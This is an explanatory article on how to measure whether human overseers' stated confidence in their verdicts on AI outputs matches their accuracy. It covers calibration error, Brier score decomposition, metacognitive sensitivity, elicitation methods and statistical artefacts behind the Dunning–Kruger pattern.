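# Measuring whether human overseers' confidence tracks the accuracy of AI outputs

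## What does it mean for an overseer's confidence to track accuracy?

An overseer is a person who judges whether an AI system's output is correct, safe or acceptable. Examples include programmers who review code from AI agents and annotators whose ratings developers use to train AI models. Overseers have some confidence in each judgment, or verdict, which they may state as a probability or mark on a five-point scale. Two properties of this confidence matter when someone else relies on it. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the overseer is right, so a calibrated overseer is right on 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, regardless of how high it is on average.

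Suppose an AI coding agent writes a function to calculate a member's running total of charges. The function is required to subtract refunds but doesn't, and the automated checks pass anyway. A reviewer reruns the supplied example, gets the expected total, and accepts the code, saying they are 90% sure it is correct.

The reviewer is invented, but the task comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of 36 Python programmers. Each participant did six tasks with a coding agent, and two of the tasks included a planted defect that the checks did not catch. After every task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their final solution met all the requirements. They handed off the planted defect unrepaired in 43 of 71 cases, and rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of those 43.

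### What depends on the number

Suppose a team merges, without further review, every change that a reviewer approves with at least 90% confidence. Over 200 such changes, the team will ship about 20 defective ones if those approvals are right 90% of the time, but about 50 if they are right only 75% of the time.

An overseer's confidence also affects who checks the output next. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 software practitioners what they do in the common situation where part of a code change is probably not wrong but they cannot verify it in time. When an AI had written the change, 43.9% said they would block it until someone resolved the doubt, 28.7% would ask for specific evidence and 16.5% would bring in another reviewer. Only 5.5% would approve it with a note, compared with 19.8% for code written by a human. These habits are self-reported,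 and people may behave differently when tired. Even if the reports are accurate, these precautions don't help when a reviewer fails to notice that something remains unverified.

Overseers' verdicts also become training labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model towards the ones raters favoured. Wrongly endorsing an answer does more harm than wrongly rejecting one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the first error teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward.

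An overseer's confidence can be used directly in training. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol by the researcher Fabien Roger in which a model picks one side of a yes-or-no question and argues for it. An evaluator then states how likely that side is to be correct, and that likelihood is the model's reward. An evaluator who is 90% sure of a wrong answer therefore gives the model almost as much reward as one who is certain of a right answer.

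Developers can also use signs of reliability to sort labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving less weight to labels from inconsistent annotators. An experiment in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) suggests how much good confidence can help. A larger language model trained on only the 30% of labels that a small model was most confident about had an accuracy score of 71.3, against 63.2 when trained on all the small model's labels. Because the labeller was a model, the experiment doesn't show whether people's confidence is informative enough for the same filter to do more than discard data.

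### Scalable oversight and red-teaming

In code review, a good programmer with enough time can usually find out whether the code works. Scalable oversight covers harder cases, with methods meant to let weaker judges supervise AI systems that know or can do more than the judges do. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a judge decides between them. In self-critique, a model lists the flaws in its own answer. Researchers have tested such protocols in experiments, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier lab using one in production. The judge in these settings often cannot redo the work but can still assess whether the arguments settle the question or only sound good, so the quality of that assessment matters more here than in ordinary review.

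Red-teaming is the deliberate search for failures in an AI system, before or after its release. A red-teamer tries to make the system do something it should not, such as leak a user's data, and then judges whether the response counts as a failure. Other people can recheck that judgement. A developer deciding whether to release the system wants to know how sure the red team is that no serious failures remain. That confidence is harder to check, because nobody knows which failures the red team missed.

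### Confidence in what?

An overseer's "90% sure" can refer to the AI's output ("this code is correct"), the overseer's own verdict ("I was right to call it defective") or a total score ("I got nine out of ten of these right"). Research on overconfidence uses all three, often under the same name.

When a reviewer accepts code as correct, their confidence in the output equals their confidence in the verdict. When they reject it, the two differ. A reviewer who gives a function a 10% chance of being correct and calls it defective is 90% sure of the verdict. A cautious reviewer may also reject code that they think is probably correct. Someone reviewing payment code, for example, might mark as defective any function they consider less than 95% likely to work. They would then call a function defective even if they gave it an 80% chance of being correct. An analyst would be wrong to read that 80%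 as confidence in the label, which is only 20%.

An overseer's confidence can match their total score without showing which verdicts are likely to be wrong. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge ten outputs and get seven right. Ana gives every verdict 70% confidence. Her confidences add up to seven, so her expected total is exactly right, but they don't help anyone find her three mistakes. Ben gives 95% to each of his seven right verdicts and 75% to each of the three wrong ones. His confidences add up to 8.9, so he overestimates his score by nearly two, but a colleague who rechecks his three least confident verdicts will catch every error. Ben's confidence is therefore far more useful for deciding what to recheck, even though Ana's predicts the total better.

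The rating that Dissanayake and colleagues collected concerns the output, including any repairs the participant made to it. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, instead asked about confidence in the verdict. They showed 86 programmers AI-written assertions (short statements about what a function should return, which a computer can check) and asked whether each one was correct and how confident they were in that judgement. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their average confidence stayed close to 4 out of 5 whether or not they were right.

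Recchia and colleagues asked participants to put probabilities on the possible answers to hard questions, before and after talking to an AI model, and to separately rate their own confidence. The model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was right most of the time but not always. Someone who knows nothing about the subject could sensibly put 75% on whatever the model answers while having almost no confidence in their own judgement. Those probabilities would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find the questions the model got wrong.

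### The 1999 study

Much of the argument about whether people know how well they are doing goes back to *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999), which reports four studies of undergraduates. In one, students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and professional comedians' ratings served as the standard. The others tested logical reasoning, English grammar and a second kind of logic puzzle. Students then estimated their percentile rank among their peers and, in all but the joke study, how many questions they had answered correctly. Kruger and Dunning sorted the students into quarters by actual score and compared each quarter's estimates with its results.

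The figures people usually quote match the first logic test, which 45 students took. The bottom quarter, 11 students, scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed their performance at the 62nd. The top quarter scored at the 86th and placed their performance at the 68th. In the other three studies, the bottom quarter placed themselves between the 53rd and 61st percentiles. The bottom quarter of any group averages about the 12.5th percentile by definition, as an article in Scientific American explains, so only the students' self-placement is a finding.

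People can also be confident about their percentile, which depends on how well others did. On that same logic test, students estimated their raw scores well on average, at 13.3 out of 20 against an actual 12.9, but they placed themselves at the 61st percentile on average, when the true average has to be 50. Part of the famous gap is therefore a mistake about other people. But the bottom quarter also misjudged their own scores, estimating an average of 14.2 correct answers when they had 9.6.

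The Dunning–Kruger pattern, whatever its cause, is that low scorers overestimate themselves most. Kruger and Dunning's explanation, the insight deficit, is that people need the same skills to recognise a right answer as to produce one, so those who lack these skills are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

Rankings and totals cannot show that directly, so in the fourth study students went through their own ten logic puzzles and marked which they thought they had got right. In the bottom quarter, students who had first received a short training in logic marked an average of 9.3 of the ten accurately, compared with 3.5 for those without training. This is weaker support than it looks, because the bottom quarter had solved an average of only 0.3 puzzles out of ten. With almost no right answers to pick out, a student's marking score was little more than a count of the puzzles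 they thought they had failed. The score measures how far students overestimated themselves, but gives very little evidence of whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Three claims that need separate tests

People who say that overseers are overconfident may mean any of three things.

Claim A is that the confidence overseers report misleads whoever relies on it. It concerns the number that the team lead or the training pipeline receives. One can test it by collecting the verdicts that overseers gave with 90% confidence and counting how many were right.

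Claim B is that overseers cannot tell which of their verdicts are wrong. It can be true when claim A is false. Ana's 70% confidence matches how often she is right, but she doesn't know which three of her verdicts are wrong.

Claim C is that weaker overseers have less insight than stronger ones, which is easily confused with the claim that they overestimate themselves more. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the six self-rated beginners repaired 16.7% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers repaired 57.1%, but the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. When confidence ratings barely change with skill, the least skilled people overestimate themselves most, even if everyone is equally able to sense which of their own solutions are faulty.

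Noise in the reports is enough to make A true while B and C are both false. Suppose all the reviewers on a team have the same, perfectly calibrated private sense of confidence. They feel 60% sure of a third of their verdicts, 75% sure of another third, and 90% sure of the rest, and each group of verdicts is right at the matching rate. Half the time, a reviewer enters the number they feel. Otherwise they enter one of the other two at random, because they are in a hurry or have no settled idea of what "75%" should feel like.

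Now look only at the verdicts that arrive marked 90%. Half of them felt like 90%, a quarter like 75% and a quarter like 60%, so the share that is right is

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.60 ≈ 0.79.

By the same sum, verdicts marked 60% are right 71% of the time. A team lead who merges everything marked 90% expects ten defects per hundred changes and gets 21, so claim A holds. Claim B fails, because each reviewer has a good private sense of which verdicts are shaky. Claim C fails too, since the reviewers are identical. Average reported confidence even equals average accuracy, at 75%, so a comparison of the two averages would find nothing wrong. (If a researcher scored these reviewers on a short test and ranked them, the unlucky ones would still look like the worst overestimators, a statistical trap that has dogged the 1999 result.)

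The right remedy depends on which claim is true. If the problem is noise, the team lead can ask each reviewer more than once and average the answers, or use past results to adjust a stated 90% to 79%. Neither method helps if the reviewers have no insight, because better questions can't draw out knowledge they don't have. The team then needs better evidence or independent checks. Giving the hard cases to the strongest reviewers because they know their own limits better makes sense only if claim C is true.

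Real data can be ambiguous between these readings. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants' confidence hardly differed between defects they repaired and defects they missed (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round of tasks, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). Those ratings alone look like a lack of insight, but participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work differed more (4.14 for the defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed). Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they caught. These numbers are small, and knowing that one has checked less carefully is not the same as suspecting a mistake. Still, the participants seem to have known something relevant to which of their solutions were faulty, and their confidence ratings reflected very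 little of it.

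## Which numbers show whether confidence tracks accuracy?

Carla, an invented overseer, gave 100 verdicts on AI outputs and stated how likely each was to be right. She stated 90% confidence in 60 verdicts, of which 45 were right, and 60% confidence in the other 40, of which 26 were right. Researchers could summarise her record with half a dozen numbers. Some help show whether her stated confidence would mislead a team lead (claim A), and others help show whether she can tell her right verdicts from her wrong ones (claim B).

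### Overconfidence and calibration error

Carla's average confidence is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.78, and her accuracy is 0.71. The difference, 0.07, is her overall overconfidence. It is easy to calculate, but it combines two opposite errors. She was overconfident in the verdicts she marked 90%, which were right 75% of the time, and underconfident in those she marked 60%, which were right 65% of the time.

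A calibration curve keeps these errors apart. It plots the share of verdicts that were right against the confidence stated for them, so a perfectly calibrated overseer's points all lie on the diagonal. Carla has one point 15 percentage points below the diagonal and another 5 points above it. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the sizes of these gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts behind each one:

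0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.60| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11.

Carla's overconfidence is smaller than her ECE because it subtracts the 0.02 instead of adding it. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows how to report the overconfident and underconfident parts separately. For a team that merges whatever Carla marks 90%, only the 0.09 matters.

ECE comes from research on machine classifiers, but it works for people too. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) used it to measure people's confidence in their own predictions when an AI model was advising them. They also labeled single predictions, calling a person overconfident if they were wrong with high confidence and underconfident if they were right with low confidence. These labels are harder to defend. If 60% counts as low, 26 of Carla's verdicts are "underconfident", but a perfectly calibrated overseer would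 have had 24 such verdicts, because they would be right 60% of the time when they were 60% confident.

When people use the whole scale, researchers have to group nearby answers into bins, and errors inside a bin can cancel. Someone who is right 95% of the time when they say 85%, and 85% of the time when they say 95%, can look perfectly calibrated if both answers fall in the same bin. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar et al., 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. For one image classifier, the usual 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, but the true error was at least twice that. This matters less for overseers who stick to a few round numbers, because each number can have its own bin.

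A bigger problem is that an overseer can get a perfect ECE without knowing which verdicts are wrong, as with Ana's flat 70%. If Omar judges the same 100 outputs as Carla, also gets 71 right, and gives every verdict 71% confidence, his overconfidence and ECE are both zero.

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting a right verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. A right verdict marked 90% costs Carla 0.01 and a wrong one costs her 0.81. At 60%, the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. Her score is therefore

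(45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 26 × 0.16 + 14 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.218.

This number reflects calibration, discrimination and the difficulty of the task all at once. A formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates them:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration − resolution.

Uncertainty depends only on how often the overseer is right: 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.2059. The calibration part is the average squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so lower is better: 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.0145. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy of each group of verdicts and overall accuracy, and higher is better: 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.71)² + 0.4 × (0.65 − 0.71)² = 0.0024. Together they give 0.2059 + 0.0145 − 0.0024 = 0.218.

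Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, describe uncertainty as the score of a "base rate judge", who always reports the overall frequency. Omar is exactly that judge. He scores 0.2059, which is better than Carla's 0.218, even though her confidence says something about where the errors are and his says nothing. (Merkle and Hartman add up the squared errors for both possible outcomes, so scores on their version are twice as large as these.)

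The uncertainty part also makes Brier scores hard to compare between tasks. An overseer who judges 95% of easy outputs correctly and reports 95% confidence in every verdict scores 0.0475, far better than Carla, even though their confidence does not discriminate between correct and incorrect verdicts.

Carla's main fault can be corrected. If the team lead reads her 90% as 75% and her 60% as 65%, the calibration part of her score falls to zero and her total score falls to 0.2035, slightly better than Omar's. The real improvement would probably be smaller, though, because the adjustment was derived from and tested on the same 100 verdicts. Bröcker (2012), in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, shows that this calculation overstates how much recalibration can achieve.

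| Measure | Carla | Carla, recalibrated | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Overconfidence | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.218 | 0.2035 | 0.2059 |
| Calibration part | 0.0145 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution part | 0.0024 | 0.0024 | 0 |
| Uncertainty part | 0.2059 | 0.2059 | 0.2059 |
| Area under the type-2 curve | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

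### Discrimination

The last row of the table comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell two kinds of thing apart. An overseer performs a "type-1" task when judging whether an output is defective or sound, and a "type-2" task when judging whether that verdict is right. Psychologists call skill at the type-2 task metacognitive sensitivity.

If Carla's 90% ratings count as high confidence, she had high confidence in 45 of her 71 right verdicts (a type-2 hit rate of 63%) and 15 of her 29 wrong ones (a type-2 false-alarm rate of 52%). Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate gives one point on her type-2 ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve. An overseer who used more levels of confidence would have more points, one for each possible cutoff between high and low confidence.

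The area under this curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to accuracy and 1 when every right verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one. Carla's 71 right and 29 wrong verdicts make 2,059 pairs. The right verdict has higher confidence in 630 pairs and the two tie in 1,039, so the area is (630 + 519.5) / 2,059 ≈ 0.56. A colleague who rechecks her 40 low-confidence verdicts will find 14 errors, while rechecking 40 at random would find 11.6 on average.

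The area depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. If Carla had said 60% and 30% instead of 90% and 60%, the area would still be 0.56, so it doesn't show whether her numbers are too high. Many studies instead report a correlation between confidence and correctness. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, advise against this because the correlation also changes with a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings.

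#### Why better overseers look more insightful

The area under the curve tends to rise with overseers' skill even when their insight stays the same. This is a drawback when testing claim C, that weaker overseers have less insight.

In signal detection theory, each output gives the overseer an impression of how faulty it is. The impressions from sound and defective outputs form two overlapping bell curves, and d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between their centres, in standard deviations. The overseer says "defective" when the impression passes a cutoff, and is more confident the further the impression is from that cutoff.

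Someone with a d′ of zero is guessing, so nothing could distinguish their right verdicts from their wrong ones. As d′ grows, the remaining errors lie mostly near the cutoff, where confidence is low, while many right verdicts lie far from it. Suppose the two bell curves have the same width, half the outputs are defective and the cutoff is midway. If two overseers both make perfect use of their impressions, one who is right 69% of the time will reach an area of about 0.66, and one who is right 84% of the time will reach about 0.80.

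Low scorers should therefore be worse at discriminating between their right and wrong answers, even if the insight deficit that Kruger and Dunning proposed doesn't exist. Fleming and Lau write of the 1999 study that it would be strange if people who performed worse did not also give noisier ratings. The open question is whether low scorers discriminate less well than their performance alone predicts.

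Meta-d′ is meant to measure how well a person's confidence tracks their accuracy. It is the d′ that a person with perfect insight would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence. Dividing it by the person's actual d′ gives a ratio, often called metacognitive efficiency, which is 1 when confidence uses all the evidence behind the verdicts.

Under the same assumptions as before, Carla's accuracy implies a d′ of about 1.11, and her hit and false-alarm rates imply a meta-d′ of about 0.52, so her ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.47. If her confidence were unrelated to accuracy, about 43 of her 60 high-confidence verdicts would be right. With the same skill and perfect insight, about 48 would be right. She got 45 right, roughly halfway between the two.

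#### How well the measures work

Researchers had mostly assumed, rather than tested, the properties that make the ratio look like the obvious choice in theory. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on six large datasets from simple visual tasks, such as deciding whether a grid holds more X's or O's. To check that each one measured insight at all, Rahnev lowered confidence by a point on a few right answers and raised it by a point on a few wrong ones. This made the ratings less informative, and all 17 measures fell, as they should.

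Most of the measures also depended heavily on task difficulty. From the hardest to the easiest condition, the area under the type-2 curve rose by an average of 2.29 standard deviations and meta-d′ by 2.47, while the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ fell by only 0.18. Subtracting d′ instead of dividing by it overcorrected more, with a fall of 0.58. The area under the curve was also more sensitive to a general tendency to give high ratings than Fleming and Lau had suggested. It rose by about half a standard deviation when Rahnev recoded the ratings to make them higher overall.

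No measure clearly beat the ratio, and Rahnev recommends keeping it as the default, but it needs a lot of data. When Rahnev split each person's trials in half, the correlation between the two scores averaged 0.42 across all the measures with 50 trials and 0.86 with 100. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, had found the ratio less reliable than this, which Rahnev attributes to datasets that mixed different conditions. Scores from different days agreed poorly. Even with 400 trials a day, the ratio's test-retest reliability was only 0.42, so a low score on one day is weak evidence that someone has poor insight.

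Rahnev advises at least 100 trials per person, or 400 for comparing individuals, ideally at a single level of difficulty. Experiments with overseers usually have far fewer. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, each programmer did six tasks. Real outputs also vary in difficulty, which inflates the ratio because a person can score higher just by noticing which items are hard. This is a problem for a psychologist who wants to isolate self-knowledge, but a team deciding what to recheck wants reviewers to notice which outputs are hard, and the plain area under the curve is higher when they do.

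### Why a calibrated overseer scores above zero

Calibration measures have their own problem with small samples. Suppose a perfectly calibrated overseer gives ten verdicts at 90% confidence and ten at 60%. Their ECE will be zero only if exactly nine of the first ten and six of the second ten are right, which happens about one time in ten. Otherwise, chance creates a gap between confidence and accuracy. ECE ignores the direction of that gap, so good and bad luck both raise it and don't cancel out over repeated tests. On average, this overseer's ECE is about 0.095.

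That is nearly as high as Carla's 0.11. It gets worse if the overseer uses more levels of confidence, since each level then has fewer verdicts. With four verdicts each at 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%, a perfectly calibrated person has an average ECE of 0.16.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) showed the same problem for machine classifiers. The researchers simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 predictions each time and 15 bins of equal width, and found that the usual calculation systematically gave large calibration errors. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of predictions worked better than bins of equal width.

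An overseer's ECE should therefore be compared not with zero but with the ECE that a calibrated person would get by luck after stating the same confidences the same number of times. For Carla's 60 and 40 verdicts, that is about 0.04. Her overconfidence at 90% is very unlikely to be luck, because if each of those verdicts had a 90% chance of being right, she would get 45 or fewer of the 60 right less than once in a thousand tests (treating the verdicts as independent).

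The evidence that she can discriminate is much weaker. If her confidence were unrelated to accuracy, her resolution would still average about 0.0021 by chance, close to the 0.0024 she got. So 100 verdicts can be enough to test claim A but far too few to test claim B. Her area of 0.56 and her ratio of 0.47 are just as uncertain, because they depend on the same difference between 75% and 65%.

One way to reduce the bias is to estimate how much of each squared gap is due to luck and subtract it. With the formula Kumar and colleagues recommend, the calibration part of Carla's Brier score drops from 0.0145 to 0.0103. In *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, Ferro and Fricker (2012) show that the standard calculation overestimates the calibration part, underestimates uncertainty, and can either overestimate or underestimate resolution. They also prove that no method can completely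 remove the bias from all three parts.

Berta and colleagues instead use some of the data to learn how to adjust the stated probabilities, then estimate calibration error by how much the adjustment helps on the rest. An adjustment that fits only chance patterns won't help on new data, so the estimate is, on average, no higher than the true calibration error. The ordinary ECE errs in the opposite direction if each stated probability has its own bin, so a researcher could sensibly report both. With 20 verdicts, however, there would be almost no data to learn the adjustment from.

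### How to ask for confidence

All of these calculations start from what overseers report, and the wording of the question decides which ones are possible.

#### Ratings and probabilities

Measuring calibration requires people to state their confidence as probabilities. As Fleming and Lau note, a rating of 4 means little outside its own experiment, but anyone can check a probability of 0.7 against how often the person was right when they gave it. The flat ratings that Kaufman and colleagues collected are still good evidence of poor discrimination, because the type-2 curve uses only the order of the ratings. Whether a 4 out of 5 overstated the programmers' accuracy depends on what they meant by it, and a researcher who converts 4 into 80% is guessing what they meant.

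A finer scale doesn't solve this. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, asked people to solve 20 logic problems with ChatGPT and to rate each answer on a 100-step slider from "unsure" to "certain". A mark at 50 could mean a 50% chance of being right, or just middling confidence. (With five possible answers to each problem, a pure guess had a 20% chance.)

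#### The range of the scale

For verdicts with two options, a confidence scale from 50% to 100% is too narrow for some overseers. Many researchers would offer it because anyone below 50% should switch to the other option, which works for an overseer who only wants to be right as often as possible. But the cautious payment-code reviewer's confidence in the label "defective" can be as low as 20%, and someone who notices a mistake just after submitting a verdict may also be below 50%.

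A scale from 0% to 100% can handle both cases, as long as the question states whether the number refers to the output or to the verdict. On any scale, random slips near the ends can only push answers inwards, which distorts averages even when people know their own accuracy well.

#### Paying for honest answers

Overseers may not bother to think about their confidence, or may want to look sure of themselves. Economists often address this by paying people according to a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people earn the most on average by reporting what they believe.

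The Brier score, used as a penalty, is proper, meaning that people minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Suppose Carla believes a verdict has a 75% chance of being right. If she reports 75%, her expected penalty is 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875. If she reports either 60% or 90%, it is 0.21. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between report and outcome would not be proper, because Carla could lower her expected penalty from 0.375 to 0.25 by reporting 100% instead of 75%.

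The Brier example also shows a weakness in the incentive to report accurately, since misreporting by 15 points barely worsens the expected score. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied how people respond to such weak incentives. They told students the chance that a red urn had been picked over a blue one, then asked them to report that chance, so they could see who misreported it. The payment rule turned each report into a chance of winning $8. When the true figure was 80%, reporting 80% gave an 84% chance of the prize, and reporting 70% gave an 83% chance.

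Students who saw these payoffs often moved their reports towards the middle. An earlier version of the study, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), found an error rate above 40%, with only 15% of participants consistently telling the truth. When the researchers left out the payoff numbers, false reports were much less common and no longer tended towards the middle.

This kind of shading can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment that had found men more overconfident than women about their rank in a contest. The gap appeared again when participants did not see the payoffs, but vanished when they did. Shading could also make overseers look better calibrated than they are. If Carla felt 90% sure but reported 80%, her ECE would fall from 0.11 to 0.05 though her beliefs hadn't changed.

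Reporting a probability that someone has just told you is easier than judging your own work. *In search of good probability assessors* (Hollard, Massoni and Vergnaud, 2016) compared three ways to measure people's confidence in their own answers: an unpaid question, a Brier-type payment and "matching probability". In matching probability, people state the chance of winning a lottery that they would find as good as being paid if their answer is right. The computer then draws a lottery at random. They play it if its chance of winning is higher than the one they stated, and otherwise they get paid if their answer was right. This rule gives them no reason to misstate the chance.

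Matching probability gave the best discrimination, and the researchers preferred it overall. The Brier-type payment reduced overconfidence, though part of that reduction may come from the same pull towards the middle. The unpaid question also produced accurate answers, so a study of overseers can still be useful if it doesn't pay them for their confidence ratings.

#### One answer per verdict or one for the whole test

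Asking "How many did you get right?" takes a few seconds and directly measures overestimation. But Fleming and Lau point out that a single answer cannot separate a general tendency to give high estimates from an inability to recognise one's mistakes. Carla could guess that she got 78 right whether she knew exactly which verdicts were doubtful or had no idea.

A good guess about the total also doesn't guarantee that confidence in each verdict is accurate. Carla could learn from past results that she usually gets about 71 out of 100 right, and still mark 60 verdicts at 90%. The team lead would then see no overestimation in her total, but would merge 15 bad outputs where her stated confidence implied six. Fernandes and colleagues asked people for both a total and their confidence in each answer, so the two can be compared for the same people.

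## How can noise and bounded scales imitate a lack of insight?

A score on a short test depends partly on luck. An overseer who judges 70% of outputs correctly in the long run may score 60% on one batch and 80% on the next, while their confidence stays at 70%. If researchers rank overseers by score, the low scorers will look overconfident and the high scorers underconfident, even if they all know their long-run accuracy exactly.

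### Luck in the score

Suppose a large group of overseers each judge 20 AI outputs. An overseer's true accuracy, p, is the share of such outputs they would get right in the long run. Their score on these 20 is

x = p + e,

where e is sampling error, the luck of the batch. Suppose also that every overseer knows p exactly and states it as their average confidence.

A researcher plots confidence against score and fits a straight line. The slope of that line is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the scores. Luck is unrelated to true accuracy, so the covariance is just the variance of p:

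slope = cov(p, p + e) / var(p + e) = var(p) / (var(p) + var(e)).

The right-hand side is the test's reliability, the share of variance in scores that reflects real differences between people. Even though these overseers know their accuracy perfectly, the slope is only as high as the reliability, which is below 1 when scores contain noise.

Suppose true accuracies average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and so a variance of 0.0064. Chance variation in a single verdict has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the true accuracy. This averages 0.70 × 0.30 − 0.0064 = 0.2036 across the group. Averaging 20 verdicts divides it by 20, leaving 0.0102. The reliability is 0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.0102) ≈ 0.39.

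Now the researcher sorts the overseers into quarters by score. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the bottom quarter averages 1.27 standard deviations below the mean, a score of about 54%. But only 39% of that shortfall reflects lower skill, so their true accuracy averages about 64%. They say 64% but scored 54%, so they appear 10 points overconfident. The top quarter say 76% but scored 86%, so they appear 10 points underconfident.

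If the bottom quarter judge another 20 outputs, they will get about 64% right, as they said. This is regression to the mean, in which people chosen for an extreme value on one measure tend to be less extreme on another that is imperfectly correlated with it.

Noise can look like a lack of insight when a researcher uses the same score to rank people by ability and to decide whether their self-estimates are too high. *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, an article from the British Psychological Society, calls this "double dipping". If a bad day puts an overseer in the bottom group, it also lowers the score that the researcher compares with their confidence.

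Longer tests reduce the problem. The table shows how overconfident the bottom quarter appears when everyone knows their own accuracy, and when nobody has any idea of it and everyone says 70%.

| Outputs per overseer | Reliability | Bottom quarter's score | Apparent overconfidence, perfect self-knowledge | Apparent overconfidence, no self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 49.2% | 15.8 points | 20.8 points |
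| 20 | 0.39 | 53.6% | 10.0 points | 16.4 points |
| 50 | 0.61 | 57.0% | 5.1 points | 13.0 points |
| 100 | 0.76 | 58.3% | 2.8 points | 11.7 points |
| 200 | 0.86 | 59.1% | 1.5 points | 10.9 points |

With 20 outputs, perfect self-knowledge and none at all differ by only about 6 points, and both produce the Dunning–Kruger pattern. With 200, the perfectly informed group is nearly flat and the ignorant group is not. Experiments with overseers tend to be at the top of this table or above it. If the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues varied in skill as much as these imaginary overseers, six tasks each would give a reliability of about 0.16. (Their comparison of beginners with advanced programmers escapes this particular trap, because it sorted people by self-rated experience and not by their scores.)

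### Doubt about one's own score

A possible reply is that Kruger and Dunning asked students how many questions they had got right on a test they had just taken, not how good they were at logic in general. For that question, a student's score has no measurement error. Replication Index's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* makes this point and concludes that critics have used "regression" to mean two separate explanations. One is that luck makes the score an imperfect measure of ability. The other is that people are unsure of their scores, so their estimates correlate only imperfectly with them.

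The second explanation is that people who have only a vague feeling about how they did on a test can sensibly guess a score close to what people like them usually get, adjusted a little for that feeling. People who did badly will then guess too high on average, and people who did well will guess too low, even without measurement error. Ackerman, Beier and Bowen simulated this in 2002 with 500 pairs of random numbers, one standing for knowledge and the other for self-rated knowledge, with a correlation of 0.19. According to Replication Index, the bottom quarter averaged 1.22 standard deviations below the mean in knowledge but only 0.21 below it in self-ratings. The top quarter averaged 1.36 above the mean in knowledge and 0.27 above it in self-ratings.

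Replication Index goes too far in calling the pattern a statistical necessity whenever people are not perfectly aware of their performance. If everyone's estimate were their actual score plus or minus a random error, the errors would average zero in every quarter and the slope would be 1, however large the errors were. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, explain that the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the estimates' spread to the scores' spread, so a low correlation can go with a slope of 1 if the estimates are more spread out than the scores. Ackerman and colleagues gave both variables the same spread, which made the slope equal to the correlation. For the pattern to appear, something has to pull the estimates towards the middle. Sensible guessing does this, and the ends of a scale can too.

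The two explanations also differ on whether anyone has made a mistake. In *Can the "Dunning-Kruger effect" be explained as a misunderstanding of regression to the mean?* (2021), Andrew Gelman argues that even if regression explains the whole pattern, it is still worth knowing that low performers overestimate how well they will do. He is right if the cause is doubt. A weak overseer who guesses 70% because most people get 70% will score lower than that, so anyone who relies on the guess will expect too much. But if the cause is luck in the score, the bottom quarter in the 20-output example overestimated only their result on one unlucky batch, and a team lead can reasonably expect them to get 64% right next time.

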